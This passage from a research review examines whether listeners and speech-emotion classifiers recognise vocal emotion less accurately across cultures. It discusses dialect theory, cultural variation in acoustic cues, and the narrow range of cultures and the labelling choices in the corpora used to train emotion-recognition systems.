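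*Cross-Cultural Emotion Recognition and In-Group Advantage in Vocal Expression* (Laukka and Elfenbein, 2021), the main summary of research on voices, combined 37 studies of speech and nonverbal vocalisations, with speakers from 26 cultural groups and listeners from 44. Listeners recognised a wide range of emotions across cultures at rates above chance, but did better with voices from their own culture. As the measured cultural distance between speakers and listeners increased, accuracy fell and the in-group advantage grew. According to *Vocal communication across cultures*, this evidence is limited because the studies defined a culture by country or language, and very few of the groups came from outside rich, industrialised societies.

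### Dialects, loyalty or language

Elfenbein and Ambady explain this advantage with dialect theory. People everywhere express emotions in mostly the same way, but each group develops its own style, much as speakers of one language develop regional dialects. Listeners learn the style around them and misread some of what departs from it. In lens model terms, foreign listeners give a speaker's vocal cues the wrong weights.

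A rival explanation is that people try harder with members of their own group. *The role of motivation and cultural dialects in the in-group advantage* (Sauter, 2013) describes some evidence for this from faces. Basketball players and other people judged faces that researchers had labelled as belonging to players or non-players. The labels affected how accurately people judged the faces, although they couldn't have changed the expressions.

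Sauter tested whether listeners make a special effort with voices from their own group. In her first experiment, 30 Dutch students heard Dutch, British and Namibian sounds of triumph, relief, amusement and sensual pleasure, without knowing that the sounds came from different countries. They recognised the Dutch sounds better than the Namibian ones, but no better than the British ones. When Sauter then asked them where each person came from, they did no better than chance. Listeners can hardly make a special effort for their own group if they can't tell who belongs to it. Students who guessed the origins better did not show a larger advantage for Dutch sounds either.

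In the second experiment, Sauter told 29 other Dutch students that one set of sounds was Dutch and another foreign. In fact, each set was half Dutch and half Namibian. The students did much better with the sounds that really were Dutch, and their beliefs about the sounds' origin made no detectable difference.

This is good evidence against motivation as the main cause, with two qualifications. First, all the listeners were Dutch, so the results can't rule out that the Namibian sounds were just less clear. Sauter replies that Himba listeners in the earlier crossed study recognised the Namibian sounds better than the British ones. Second, listeners can't tell where a person comes from by a laugh or a sigh, but they know at once when speech is in an unknown language. Liang's listeners even knew in advance which language they would hear, so some of their 8 points could still be due to effort.

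The remaining explanation is familiarity with the language. Korean, unlike Dutch, uses pitch movements to mark short groups of words within a larger phrase. A Dutch listener might mistake one of these routine movements for a sign of feeling, even if Koreans have no distinctive way of sounding angry or sad. Liang's shared nonsense sentence avoids unfamiliar consonants but not unfamiliar pitch movements. Sauter's results show that familiarity with the language can't fully explain the advantage, because sighs and laughs contain no words. Finding out how much it matters for speech requires studying people who know a second language.

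### What a second language adds

Two experiments at McGill University in Montreal used meaningless sentences spoken in angry, fearful, happy and sad voices. Zhang and Pell played English, Mandarin and Hindi speech to 24 Canadians and 23 recent arrivals from China. Most of the Chinese listeners knew some English. In *Speak or shout?*, Pell, Cui and colleagues (2026) tested 25 native speakers of Mandarin and 25 of Arabic. All 50 spoke English well, and none knew the other group's language.

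They scored accuracy with the unbiased hit rate, which penalises listeners for overusing a label. For anger, it multiplies the share of angry clips that a listener calls angry by the share of the listener's "angry" answers that are right. Someone who hears ten angry clips and calls eight of them angry, but also says "angry" to eight clips that aren't, scores 0.8 × 0.5 = 0.40. The scores below are averages across the four emotions, and those from the later study are for complete sentences.

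| Experiment | Listeners | Mandarin | English | Hindi | Arabic |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Zhang and Pell | Canadian | 0.53 | 0.77 | 0.40 | |
| Zhang and Pell | Chinese | 0.78 | 0.62 | 0.44 | |
| Pell and colleagues | Chinese | 0.63 | 0.37 | | 0.41 |
| Pell and colleagues | Arab | 0.56 | 0.56 | | 0.56 |

Zhang and Pell's experiment gives a clear in-group advantage. The same-culture average for English and Mandarin is about 0.78 and the other-culture average about 0.58, a difference of 0.20. (Liang reported plain percentages, so this is not directly comparable with the 8 points.)

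The Chinese listeners knew English and scored 0.18 higher on it than on Hindi, but this is probably mostly because the Hindi recordings were harder. The Canadians also scored 0.13 higher on Mandarin than on Hindi, though most of them knew neither language. In earlier tests, native speakers of each language recognised the emotion in 90% of the English clips, 85% of the Mandarin clips and only 70% of the Hindi clips. Those gaps are large enough to account for both differences.

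In the later experiment, the Chinese listeners recognized emotion no better in English than in Arabic, although they had been learning English since about age eight, rated their English listening at 8.6 out of 10, and knew no Arabic. Knowing a language's words and sounds evidently doesn't teach people how its speakers sound when they are upset. This fits dialect theory, which holds that listeners pick up a style by living among people who use it.

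Elfenbein and Ambady's data fit this too. The in-group advantage was smaller between groups with more contact, which they measured by whether the groups lived in the same country, how near they were and how much they telephoned each other. Members of majorities were also worse at judging minorities' emotions than minorities were at judging theirs. People in a minority hear the majority constantly, while many people in the majority can go for days without hearing a minority's voices. Motivation could also explain the difference, since people in a minority often have good reason to pay attention to the majority's moods. Contact and motivation are hard to separate outside the laboratory.

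### The Arab listeners

Pell and colleagues concluded that their Chinese listeners had an in-group advantage but their Arab listeners did not. The Chinese listeners did far better in Mandarin than in Arabic, while the Arab listeners did equally well in both, and better in Mandarin on excerpts of up to 600 milliseconds. The Arab listeners' results seem to conflict with dialect theory.

A crossed calculation gives a different result. For complete sentences in Mandarin and Arabic, the average score was about 0.60 when listeners heard their own culture and about 0.49 when they heard the other, an advantage of 0.11. The Mandarin recordings were also easier, scoring about 0.10 higher than the Arabic ones when averaged over both groups of listeners. Chinese listeners therefore had two advantages with Mandarin, because it was both familiar and easier. For Arab listeners, the difficulty of the Arabic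 recordings almost exactly cancelled out the benefit of familiarity, so a one-way comparison of their Arabic and Mandarin scores hides that benefit.

Pell and colleagues' figures support this reading. Arab listeners recognized emotions in Arabic better than Chinese listeners did, and Chinese listeners did better than Arab listeners in Mandarin. The same calculation gives an own-culture advantage of only 0.03 to 0.05 for the short excerpts, so most of the advantage seems to depend on what speakers do later in a sentence.

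The experiment is still a weak basis for claims about Arabic or Mandarin, because each language had just one male and one female speaker. If one of the Mandarin speakers happened to be very expressive, emotions in Mandarin would seem easy to recognize. The choice of recordings can matter a lot. In the table, Chinese listeners living in Montreal scored 0.62 on English in one experiment and 0.37 in the other, a difference larger than the in-group advantage in either experiment.

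The size of the advantage also depends on the emotion. In Zhang and Pell's data it was 0.35 for happiness, 0.21 for fear, 0.13 for anger and 0.11 for sadness. Canadians were particularly bad at recognizing happiness in Mandarin. Liang found that Korean listeners did about equally well with Dutch and Korean voices for the high-arousal emotions (joy, pride, anger and fear), and that their whole advantage came from the low-arousal ones. The Dutch listeners, however, had a larger advantage for high-arousal emotions, so high arousal does not consistently reduce the advantage.

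### The trouble with cultural distance

If style differs between cultures, one would like to predict by how much. Laukka and Elfenbein measured cultural distance with the dimensions of Geert Hofstede, a Dutch social psychologist who gave countries scores for traits such as individualism and acceptance of unequal power. His scores came from surveys of values that began with employees of IBM. A simple way to turn them into a distance between countries $a$ and $b$ is

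$$D_{ab}=\sqrt{\sum_i (h_{ai}-h_{bi})^2}$$

where $h_{ai}$ is the score of country $a$ on dimension $i$.

This formula doesn't include any measure of voices. A country's attitude to hierarchy may well influence how people talk to their boss, but two countries could have similar values and quite different habits of speech. The correlation that Laukka and Elfenbein found may also be partly due to lack of contact between countries, rather than to distance in values itself. Countries with similar values are often neighbours, speak related languages and watch each other's films, and more contact goes with a smaller in-group advantage.

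The measure also gives every pair of people in the same country a distance of zero, so it cannot predict an in-group advantage between two groups of Americans. *Cultural in-group advantage* tested African American and European American students, along with international students from Africa and Europe, on American faces and voices. It found an in-group advantage in some comparisons, more often by culture than by race. The measure also cannot represent the asymmetry between majorities and minorities, because the distance from $a$ to $b$ always equals the distance from $b$ to $a$.

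Predictions for particular pairs of countries have a mixed record. Sauter's Dutch listeners did as well with British sounds as with Dutch ones and worse with Namibian ones, as expected. But when Liang played Dutch and Korean recordings to American and French listeners, they did only slightly better with the Dutch voices, and the difference was not statistically reliable. French listeners also did no better than Americans with Korean, although French and Korean organise the rhythm and melody of phrases in similar ways. Pell and colleagues say that their results conflict with the claim that recognition depends on distance. That goes too far, since a correlation across dozens of cultures can hold despite an exception, especially one based on two speakers per language. Still, a Hofstede score is not a reliable guide to whether software trained on Dutch voices will work in Seoul.

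### From listeners to machines

Liang also trained a support vector machine, a standard method for sorting items into categories, to predict the emotion in the Dutch and Korean recordings from 17 acoustic measurements per clip. The measurements covered pitch, loudness, spectrum, duration and small irregularities in the voice. On clips left out of its training, the machine did about as well as listeners from the speaker's own culture. Like the human listeners, it did better within a language than across languages.

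Group loyalty and comprehension of Dutch or Korean can't affect a support vector machine's scores, so the result suggests that differences in sound are enough to produce an in-group advantage, as dialect theory holds. The within-language scores are probably too high, though. Liang left out one clip at a time, so the training data still contained other clips by the same actor, and some of the machine's advantage may have come from training on the same voices.

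Given the evidence on listeners, it is reasonable to expect a system trained on one culture to do worse on another, but the evidence is a poor guide to how much worse. A student in Seoul has heard foreigners in films and on the street, while a system may have learned its emotion labels from a few dozen people. But a system can also learn from more cultures than any listener has lived in, and it may rely on words or on cues that people ignore. Researchers have to run the crossed design on the systems themselves to measure the drop in performance.

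The in-group advantage also doesn't quite measure what matters to a call-centre worker whose voice is scored by software. Psychologists want to remove differences in how clear the speakers are, because those differences get in the way of their question, but the worker has no reason to want them removed. If the software makes more mistakes about people from one country because their voices give fewer cues it can use, their scores are wrong whether or not a mismatch of dialects is the cause.

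The worker in the call centre example was not expressing anger, and these experiments also do not measure how often a foreign listener would hear anger anyway. Liang, Zhang and Pell, and Pell and colleagues all offered "neutral" as an answer, but none of them included neutral speech among the test recordings. They measured how often listeners miss or confuse emotions that a foreign speaker is trying to express.

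## How speakers' acoustic cues differ between cultures

Listeners can judge a speaker accurately even when they rely partly on an uninformative cue. *Vocal communication across cultures* describes an experiment in which Americans judged men's physical strength from speech recorded in Romania, Argentina, Bolivia and the United States. On average they rated the stronger men higher, and they relied partly on pitch. But pitch was unrelated to strength among these men, so the listeners must have used something else in the voices to judge accurately. A researcher who knew only which cues the listeners used would have wrongly concluded that stronger men speak at a different pitch.

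The in-group advantage found in listening studies suggests that speakers from different cultures express emotion differently in some way, but it doesn't show which acoustic cues differ or by how much. Researchers have to measure the speech itself to test whether expression varies.

Acoustic measurements don't depend on whether participants understand an unfamiliar task, and they have shown that people in different countries share some vocal habits. According to the same review, when researchers asked Canadians, Cubans and Poles to sound bigger than they were, all three groups lowered their pitch and changed the resonances of their voices to suggest a longer vocal tract. Emotion is harder to study this way because researchers can't measure a speaker's anger as they can height. They mostly record actors and use the emotion each actor was meant to express as the label.

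### Twenty-four corpora in one model

To compare speakers around the world, van Rijn and Larrouy-Maestri (2023), in *Modelling individual and cross-cultural variation in the mapping of emotions*, combined existing recordings. They requested 200 corpora, obtained 42 and kept 24, all with full sentences, healthy adult speakers and a known intended emotion for each recording. Together, these corpora contain 3,252 minutes of speech by 432 people, who say 2,963 different sentences in an angry, disgusted, fearful, happy, sad, surprised or neutral voice. But four countries supplied 87% of the data, as van Rijn reports in *Characterizing Emotional Prosody using Human-in-the-Loop Algorithms* (2025).

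Van Rijn and Larrouy-Maestri used the same software on every recording to measure 88 acoustic features from an extended version of the GeMAPS list. Many of these features are correlated, so the researchers condensed them into seven uncorrelated factors.

| Factor | What it mainly reflects | Share of the variation in the features |
|---|---|---|
| Voice quality | Balance of energy between low and high frequencies | 12% |
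| Loudness | Loudness, and how fast the spectrum changes | 11% |
| Pitch and formants | Pitch, and the resonances of the vocal tract | 10% |
| Rhythm and tempo | Durations | 10% |
| Shimmer | Uneven strength from one vocal-fold vibration to the next | 6% |
| Pitch variation | Changes in pitch, and uneven timing of the vibrations | 4% |
| MFCC 3 | One component of the overall shape of the spectrum | 4% |

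The shares add up to 57%, so the model leaves out much of what the software measured. This keeps the model simple enough for a person to inspect.

For each emotion $k$ except neutral, the model computes a score from a clip's seven factor values, $x_1$ to $x_7$:

$$\text{score}_k = a_k+\sum_{j=1}^{7}\left(b_{kj}+c_{kj}+g_{kj}+u_{kj}\right)x_j$$

The coefficient $b_{kj}$ measures how strongly factor $j$ points towards emotion $k$ in the shared mapping, which is the same for everybody. The other three coefficients are deviations from that mapping for the speaker's culture ($c$), the speaker's sex ($g$) and the individual speaker ($u$). The starting value $a_k$ mainly allows for some corpora containing more clips of an emotion than others. "Culture" here means a combination of country and language, so American English and Canadian English count as two cultures.

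Neutral always scores 0. The model turns the scores into probabilities with the formula

$$p_k=\frac{\exp(\text{score}_k)}{\sum_m \exp(\text{score}_m)}$$

and picks the label with the highest probability. When a group has few recordings or extreme values, the fitting procedure pulls its coefficients towards the overall average, so a few odd clips do not turn into a national style.

An invented example shows how the same voice can get different labels. A clip is one unit above average in both loudness and pitch, and average in everything else. For simplicity, the example assumes that there are only three possible labels, the starting values are zero and the speaker's sex makes no difference. In the shared mapping, anger has coefficients of 1.0 for loudness and 0.6 for pitch, so it scores 1.6. Happiness has coefficients of 0.6 and 0.8, so it scores 1.4.

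In culture A, loudness is a stronger sign of anger (a deviation of +0.4) and a weaker sign of happiness (−0.2). In culture B, high pitch is a weaker sign of anger (−0.8) and a stronger sign of happiness (+0.6). One speaker from culture B departs from the local style, with further deviations for high pitch of +1.0 for anger and −0.5 for happiness.

| Coefficients used | Anger score | Happiness score | Probability of anger | Probability of happiness | Probability of neutral | Label |
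|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Shared mapping only | 1.6 | 1.4 | 49% | 41% | 10% | Anger |
| Culture A | 2.0 | 1.2 | 63% | 28% | 9% | Anger |
| Culture B | 0.8 | 2.0 | 21% | 70% | 9% | Happiness |
| One speaker from culture B | 1.8 | 1.5 | 52% | 39% | 9% | Anger |

The clip is identical in every row. A system that used only the shared mapping would misclassify the emotions of most people from culture B who sounded like this. Even if it accounted for culture B, it would still misclassify the last speaker's emotion.

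Fitted coefficients can produce much more confident predictions. Van Rijn works through one such prediction for a Kenyan man's anger. Loudness adds 4.8 to the anger score and pitch variation adds 2.7, while voice quality subtracts 2. The smaller terms and the starting value bring the total to 6.6. The next highest label scores 0.9, so the model gives anger a probability of more than 99%.

### How much the mappings vary

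Van Rijn and Larrouy-Maestri first let the mapping between acoustic cues and emotions differ by corpus, without including culture in the model. Averaged over all the corpora, the coefficients mostly agreed with earlier reviews. Angry speech, for instance, tended to be loud. The model could estimate each coefficient precisely within a corpus, but the estimates often differed between corpora by more than sampling error could explain. For example, loudness was a much stronger sign of anger in some corpora than in others.

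The stability within corpora applies to averages. Individual speakers differ a lot from one another, even when the model estimates the average for their corpus precisely.

Van Rijn and Larrouy-Maestri then compared models that allowed for different kinds of variation, using a criterion that rewards a good fit and penalises complexity. A model with separate mappings for each country did slightly better than one with separate mappings for each language, and combining the two did better still. The best model added deviations for sex and for individual speakers. They also tried to account for how close cultures are to one another, using Hofstede's dimensions for countries and similarity of vocabulary for languages, but those models did not converge on a stable solution.

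Unweighted average recall on the data used for fitting was 40.8% with the shared mapping alone, 48.6% when the model also included the speaker's culture, and 69.8% when it included culture, sex and speaker identity. The simplest model often misclassified happiness as anger and neutral speech as sadness.

These figures are for recordings used to train the model. When van Rijn and Larrouy-Maestri tested a model of this type on speakers who weren't in its training data, UAR was 22.7%. A support vector machine, the method Liang used for Dutch and Korean, reached 25.5% on the same task, so the low score isn't specific to their model. Their model's score is slightly above the 14.3% expected by chance with seven labels, which means that some of the mapping carries over to new speakers.

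The last model has more than 20,000 speaker-specific coefficients, because it fits eight numbers (seven factors and a starting value) for each of six emotions in each of 432 speakers. None of these coefficients helps with a person who isn't in the data, so the 69.8% doesn't show how well a product could do. The rise from 48.6% to 69.8% is better evidence of how much people vary, though some of it may come from the model fitting chance features of the recordings.

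Van Rijn and Larrouy-Maestri also calculated how much each part of the model contributed to its predictions. The shared mapping contributed only about 20–25%. The speaker's own deviations contributed the most for every emotion except surprise, and culture contributed the second most for most emotions.

The calculation behind the one-quarter figure adds up the sizes of all the terms in a score, ignoring their signs, and then takes each part's share of the total. Deviations with opposite signs therefore make the shared part look smaller than its effect on the score, so the figure does not show that only a quarter of vocal emotion is universal. In the invented example, the last speaker's anger score has 1.6 from the shared mapping, −0.8 from culture and +1.0 from the individual. The two deviations nearly cancel out, leaving a score of 1.8, close to the shared mapping's 1.6. Yet the shared mapping's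 share is only 1.6 out of 3.4, or 47%.

The shared part appears more important in another of their analyses, which compared whole mappings. On average, one culture's anger was more like another culture's anger than like any other emotion, but the resemblance was mild, and even weaker between individuals. In the shared mapping, only sadness had a distinctive profile, while fear, happiness and surprise had similar profiles.

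Cultural differences are also hard to define because, as Larrouy-Maestri and colleagues found, no emotion has a settled acoustic description to compare against. For example, Van Rijn and Larrouy-Maestri note that different studies have associated sadness with low, moderate and increased variation in pitch.

When studies in different countries find different acoustic profiles for an emotion such as sadness, culture is only one possible reason. Some studies use a single vowel and others whole sentences, and a drawn-out "ah" has a different spectrum from a sentence with consonants. Some use acted speech and others spontaneous speech. Even nonsense sentences follow the sound patterns of a particular language, so they can sound foreign to speakers of another.

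### When a corpus passes for a culture

The same problem affects the 24 corpora. The model with a separate mapping for each corpus fitted better than the one with a separate mapping for each culture. This is unsurprising because most corpora come from a single country and language, so a separate mapping for each corpus generally captures cultural differences along with everything else peculiar to each recording project.

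Van Rijn and Larrouy-Maestri argue that a corpus is an artificial category that stands in for finer social groups. This is plausible, since researchers often recruit speakers from one city or university, whose style may differ from that of the country at large. But recording rooms, microphones and instructions also differ between corpora. Van Rijn later listed this lack of standardisation among the main limitations of the work and noted that it could exaggerate the differences between them.

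Emotion labels can also differ in meaning. Suppose a team in one country asks its actors for anger and gets shouting, while a team in another uses a word that covers quiet resentment and gets clipped, low speech. If both corpora were labeled "anger" in English, the difference would appear in a model as cultural, although it would strictly be a difference between two emotions. Van Rijn and Larrouy-Maestri treated emotions as the same only if their English translations were identical, which keeps "fear" apart from "anxiety" but can't detect a loose translation.

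Their best model has this problem too. Its starting values differ between corpora, to allow for how common each emotion is, but it has no corpus-specific coefficients for loudness, pitch and the other factors. If one team's instructions made its actors unusually loud when angry, the model could account for this only by adjusting the coefficients for culture, sex or speaker. The culture and speaker coefficients therefore probably include some effects of recording, but nobody can work out how much from these data.

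The measure of culture is also rough, because the model uses the country where a corpus was recorded and some speakers may have grown up elsewhere. Assigning speakers to the wrong culture would tend to hide real cultural differences, whereas differences in procedure would tend to create false ones. The 24 corpora can't show which effect is larger.

### Recording several cultures in the same way

Giving speakers from several cultures the same task isolates culture better. Rockstuhl, Iraki, Laukka, Elfenbein and colleagues (2016) did this in *The expression and recognition of emotions in the voice across five nations*, with 100 professional actors from Australia, India, Kenya, Singapore and the United States. The actors all spoke standard sentences in English, so the words did not vary with the emotion. They portrayed anger, contempt, fear, happiness, interest, lust, pride, relief, sadness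 and shame, as well as a neutral state.

The acoustic analysis showed many similarities between the five groups, but also systematic differences. Listeners from all five nations then judged speakers from all five. They did better than chance with foreign voices and better still with voices from their own nation. This advantage varied by emotion.

Rockstuhl and colleagues then used the lens model to compare how speakers and listeners used the cues. Speakers in different nations used the cues in fairly similar ways, and so did listeners, but with subtle differences. Listeners' use of the cues matched speakers' use, a match measured by $G$ in the lens model equation, more closely when both came from the same nation. This result supports dialect theory more directly than listeners' scores alone could.

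Using one language removes many differences in vocabulary and grammar, but not in accent. People in the five countries don't all speak English as their first language. Washington University in St. Louis describes a related experiment in which the Indian listeners were fluent in English but reported Nepali, Assamese, Hindi and Tibetan as their main languages. If the same was true of the Indian actors, some of the acoustic differences may come from those languages rather than from rules about showing emotion. A shared language could also make the groups more alike than most pairs of cultures, since English speakers everywhere can watch the same films.

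Neiberg, Laukka and Elfenbein (2011), in *Intra-, inter-, and cross-cultural classification of vocal affect*, trained support vector machines on recordings from this project, which covered 11 emotions at three levels of intensity. The classifiers used measurements of pitch, loudness, formants, voice source and duration. When training and test speakers came from the same culture, average recall was about 2.4 to 3 times chance. Chance is about 9% with 11 categories, so the classifiers recognised roughly 22–27% of the clips.

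When the test speakers came from a different culture, recall fell by a relative 26% for high-intensity emotions, 32% for medium and 34% for low. A machine that recognised 27% of clips from its own culture would therefore recognise 20% after a 26% loss. Even the worst combination, a 34% loss from 22%, leaves more than 14%, which is still above chance. This suggests that only some of the patterns the machines learned applied in other cultures.

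The loss was largest for the mildest expressions, which is a concern for call monitoring. But the gap between 26% and 34% is modest, and the actors produced each level of intensity on request. Neiberg and colleagues also reported a preliminary finding that the loss was smallest for lust and sadness. The sadness result fits the distinctive profile that van Rijn and Larrouy-Maestri found for that emotion.

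Other researchers found no consistent loss. For *Superior Communication of Positive Emotions Through Nonverbal Vocalisations Compared to Speech Prosody*, researchers recorded 20 Dutch speakers and 20 Mandarin speakers in the same Amsterdam laboratory, using the same procedure in each speaker's own language. The Mandarin speakers had been in the Netherlands for at most three months. Each person expressed 22 positive emotions, once without words and once while saying the number 647. The researchers trained several kinds of classifier to choose among eight emotions at a time, so chance was 12.5%. The percentages below are for the most accurate classifier in each condition.

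| Training speakers | Test speakers | Nonverbal vocalisations | Speech |
|---|---|---|---|
| Dutch | Dutch | 27.2 | 12.8 |
| Mandarin | Dutch | 30.4 | 15.5 |
| Mandarin | Mandarin | 31.5 | 17.0 |
| Dutch | Mandarin | 31.9 | 15.1 |

For nonverbal vocalisations, the classifiers' average accuracy is 29.4% within a culture and 31.1% across cultures. The classifiers had no in-group advantage, although Dutch and Mandarin are very different languages and the two countries score far apart on Hofstede's cultural dimensions. This suggests that some of the differences between separately recorded corpora would disappear if all the speakers were recorded in the same laboratory.

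But this is weak evidence that the differences are small in ordinary speech. The classifiers hardly beat chance on speech from their own culture, so their accuracy could not fall much on speech from another. The researchers trained the same-culture classifiers on only 60% of the recordings and kept the rest for testing, while the cross-culture classifiers could presumably use a whole set. The result also varied with the method. With a linear support vector machine, training on Mandarin rather than Dutch speakers lowered accuracy on the Dutch nonverbal sounds from 26.9% to 22.7%. The experiment included no negative emotions, so it provides no evidence about anger.

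On balance, speakers from different cultures use partly different acoustic cues for the same emotion, even when they speak the same language and follow the same instructions. But the differences were subtle in the best-controlled comparison, and the much larger variation across the 24 corpora probably overstates the effect of culture.

### Individual differences and group averages

If individuals differ more than cultures do, culture might matter little to emotion-recognition software. A study of bilingual speakers seems to support this. *Speaker or Language?* (Hosseini-Kivanani, Taghva and colleagues, 2026) compared ten Luxembourg politicians speaking Luxembourgish and French, using 20 spontaneous sentences per person in each language. It studied charisma rather than emotion, but many of its 41 acoustic features are the kind emotion researchers use. For a typical feature, stable differences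 between speakers accounted for 56% of the variation and language for 0.5%.

The 0.5% is a median, however, so it doesn't reflect large effects found in fewer than half of the features. Language had a statistically reliable effect on 18 of the 41 features. Luxembourgish had more energy in almost every frequency band from 250 to 3,750 Hz, usually by more than one standard deviation. Differences of that size account for far more than 0.5% of the variation in those bands.

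Hosseini-Kivanani and colleagues interpret the extra energy as a more "present" voice, suited to an informal language of local identity, and see French as the more restrained language of institutions. They compared the same ten people in both languages and chose recordings from similar settings. But the speeches differed, and a closer microphone or another room could also raise the energy across many bands, so it is hard to separate the speaker's style from the effects of the recording.

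More generally, group differences can do harm even when individual differences are large. Suppose a system gives calm speech an average anger score of 0.4 for one group and 0.5 for another. Within each group, the scores follow a bell curve with a standard deviation of 0.2, and any score above 0.7 triggers an alert. If the groups are equally large, group membership accounts for only about 6% of the variation in scores, yet the system raises a false alert for about 7% of the first group's calm clips and 16% of the second's.

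These numbers are invented, but the effect is general. Alerts come from the upper end of the curve, where a small shift in the average can greatly change the count. So one culture can get more than twice as many false alerts even when speaker identity accounts for ten times as much variation as culture.

Large individual differences also affect how to fix the system. Adding recordings from the call-centre worker's country would help with ways of speaking that are common there, but would do little for a worker who sounds unusual even at home. Comparing each worker with their own ordinary voice would address both problems, at least for calm speech. The system would still need data on how that worker sounds when angry, which the 24 corpora suggest also differs from person to person.

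## What the training recordings contain and who labels them

Cultural differences in expression cause errors only if a system hasn't learned them. The second premise is that systems haven't, because they are trained mostly on acted speech from few cultures. Five corpora show how much the training material varies.

| Corpus | Speakers | Language | Amount | Kind of speech | Source of the label |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
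| EmoDB | 10 actors | German | 817 clips, about 0.6 hours | Acted | Instruction to the actor, checked by 20 students |
| IEMOCAP | 10 actors | English | About 12 hours | Acted, partly improvised | At least 3 raters per utterance |
| RAVDESS | 24 actors | English | 1,440 clips, about 1.5 hours | Acted | Instruction to the actor |
| MSP-Podcast | More than 3,600 people | English | 409 hours | Natural | At least 5 raters per clip |
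| BIIC-Podcast | Unknown number | Taiwanese Mandarin | About 150 hours | Natural | Raters following MSP-Podcast's protocol |

### From ten actors to six thousand podcasts

Researchers at the Technical University of Berlin recorded EmoDB in 1998 to study how emotion changes pronunciation. *EmoDB 2.0* (Burkhardt, Schrüfer and colleagues, 2025) reports that more than 3,000 studies have since used it, mostly for machine learning. Actors spoke ten everyday sentences in six emotions and a neutral voice, and 20 students judged the results. Until 2025, the public version left out 281 of the 817 clips because fewer than 80% of the students had recognised the emotion. Nearly all the angry clips passed, but almost half of the sad ones failed. Since the actors and students were all native German speakers, a system trained on the old version learned only from portrayals that Germans easily recognise.

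RAVDESS is almost as narrow. Major and Chatterjee (2026), in *Acoustic analyses of the RAVDESS corpus of emotional stimuli*, describe its speakers as 24 professional actors working in Toronto, aged 21 to 33, 20 of whom identified as Caucasian. They spoke two sentences, "Kids are talking by the door" and "Dogs are sitting by the door", in a neutral North American accent. Even so, the actors sounded different from one another. For portrayals at normal intensity, emotion and the other planned factors explained 51% of the variation in average loudness, and accounting for differences between actors raised this to 85%.

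For IEMOCAP, ten actors performed scripts and improvised scenes in pairs. The University of Southern California, which made the corpus, had at least three people label each utterance. The labels include an emotion category and ratings of arousal, valence and dominance.

Busso, Lotfian and colleagues (2025, *The MSP-Podcast Corpus*) built MSP-Podcast by cutting 6,007 English-language podcasts, talk shows and lectures into turns of 2.75 to 11 seconds. They removed clips with music, too much noise, overlapping voices or fewer than five words. Nobody told the speakers which emotion to portray, so the speech is natural in that sense. But podcasters are addressing an audience, and the filtering removed the kind of noise and short replies that are common in phone calls.

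Because most podcast speech is neutral, the team ran emotion-recognition models over millions of turns and sent annotators the ones the models rated most emotional. In a test set made without this step, 46% of the clips were labeled neutral, compared with about 30% in the whole corpus.

Selecting clips with existing models could carry the bias of older corpora into the new one, because some of the models were trained on IEMOCAP and other acted American speech. If a community expresses anger quietly, those models may not select its angry clips, so the annotators would never hear them. Busso and colleagues reduced the risk by using more than 48 selection criteria from different kinds of model. This limits the effect of any one model's bias but doesn't help if all the models miss the same style.

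In *An Intelligent Infrastructure Toward Large Scale Naturalistic Affective Speech Corpora Collection*, Upadhyay, Chien and colleagues applied the same approach to podcasts in Taiwanese Mandarin to create BIIC-Podcast. Busso and colleagues give its size as 147 hours, while *Speaker Style-Aware Phoneme Anchoring for Improved Cross-Lingual Speech Emotion Recognition* (2025) gives 157. Different teams made the two podcast corpora, but *How Language-Independent Are Emotional Attributes?* (2026) describes them as intentionally very similar, with the same labelling protocol. Comparing them therefore avoids many of the procedural differences that made van Rijn and Larrouy-Maestri's 24 corpora hard to interpret.

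### Counting corpora and counting hours

*VoxEmo* (Zhang, Chou and colleagues, 2026) brings together 35 corpora in 15 languages to test speech models. Actors recorded 28 of the corpora, but these contain only about 179 of the 714 hours, or a quarter. MSP-Podcast and BIIC-Podcast together contain two thirds of the hours. Wagner and colleagues trained their system to score emotion using only podcasts.

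The distinction between acted and natural speech is also not clear-cut. Zhang and colleagues count the MELD corpus among their recordings "in the wild", although its clips come from the sitcom *Friends*. Busso and colleagues list it as acted. MELD contains only 12 hours, so reclassifying it would hardly change the totals.

The claim that the recordings cover few cultures is better supported. English and Mandarin account for 88% of the hours in the collection. The other 13 languages share 83 hours, half of them in Thai. Amharic, the only African language, has about two hours, and Spanish has twelve minutes. Zhang and colleagues class some of the corpora as natural, and only one of these is in a language other than English or Mandarin. It contains 400 clips from Urdu talk shows, about 20 minutes in all.

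Busso and colleagues list other datasets outside this collection. Dusha has 347 hours of Russian speech from 8,308 people, partly acted and partly from podcasts. CEMO has 20 hours of French service calls, which are closer to the call-centre case than any podcast. A developer working in Russian or French can do much better than the benchmark suggests.

We also learn little about cultures within a language by counting languages, because English-language podcasts can come from Lagos or Glasgow. Busso and colleagues looked for speakers from diverse backgrounds, but they report a breakdown only by gender, so we can't tell how many of their 409 hours come from speakers from any particular country.

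Pretraining has also weakened the premise by exposing models to a far wider range of voices than any emotion corpus contains, but the emotion labels have not widened to the same extent. Audio Flamingo 3, a model that takes in sound and answers in text, was trained on more than nine million question-and-answer pairs, which its developers have released. The emotion recordings in these data include IEMOCAP, performed by ten actors, and MELD, taken from a sitcom.

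The developers of Qwen2-Audio, a similar model, say they trained it on 370,000 hours of recordings but have not disclosed what the recordings are. Outsiders therefore can't rule out that the training data included the clips used to test it. Zhang and colleagues suspect from its results that it was trained on little Urdu. Asking it to transcribe the speech before labelling its emotion improved the labels on all of the seven natural corpora except the Urdu one.

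The German company audEERING offers an open emotion model and names MSP-Podcast as the corpus used to tune it. If the supplier of a call-centre system doesn't disclose this much, its customers can't find out who labelled the recordings, what the labels were supposed to mean, or whether the system has learned from anyone who talks like their staff.

### What a label can stand for

An emotion label could record what the speaker felt, what the speaker intended to convey, or what listeners heard. Suppose a call-centre worker is irritated but tries to sound friendly, and the customer thinks the worker sounds bored. Irritation, friendliness and boredom would each be a correct label for the clip, depending on which of the three it records.

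EmoDB and RAVDESS use intended labels, though many EmoDB clips were then removed based on the students' votes. The two podcast corpora and all the other natural corpora in Zhang and colleagues' collection use perceived labels. Researchers have little choice, because nobody gave the podcast speakers an emotion to express.

Recording what speakers felt is much harder, because someone has to ask them, and they may not know or may not want to say. Some of the actors in IEMOCAP rated their own performances, but an actor can recognise a good portrayal of anger without having been angry. Burkhardt and colleagues acknowledge this problem but still defend acted speech, because it is clear and easy to record under controlled conditions, and because some applications deal with deliberate expression. These are good reasons to use acted recordings for synthetic speech, where the aim is to produce a convincing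 performance, but not for monitoring a worker who isn't trying to express anything.

### One set of recordings with two sets of labels

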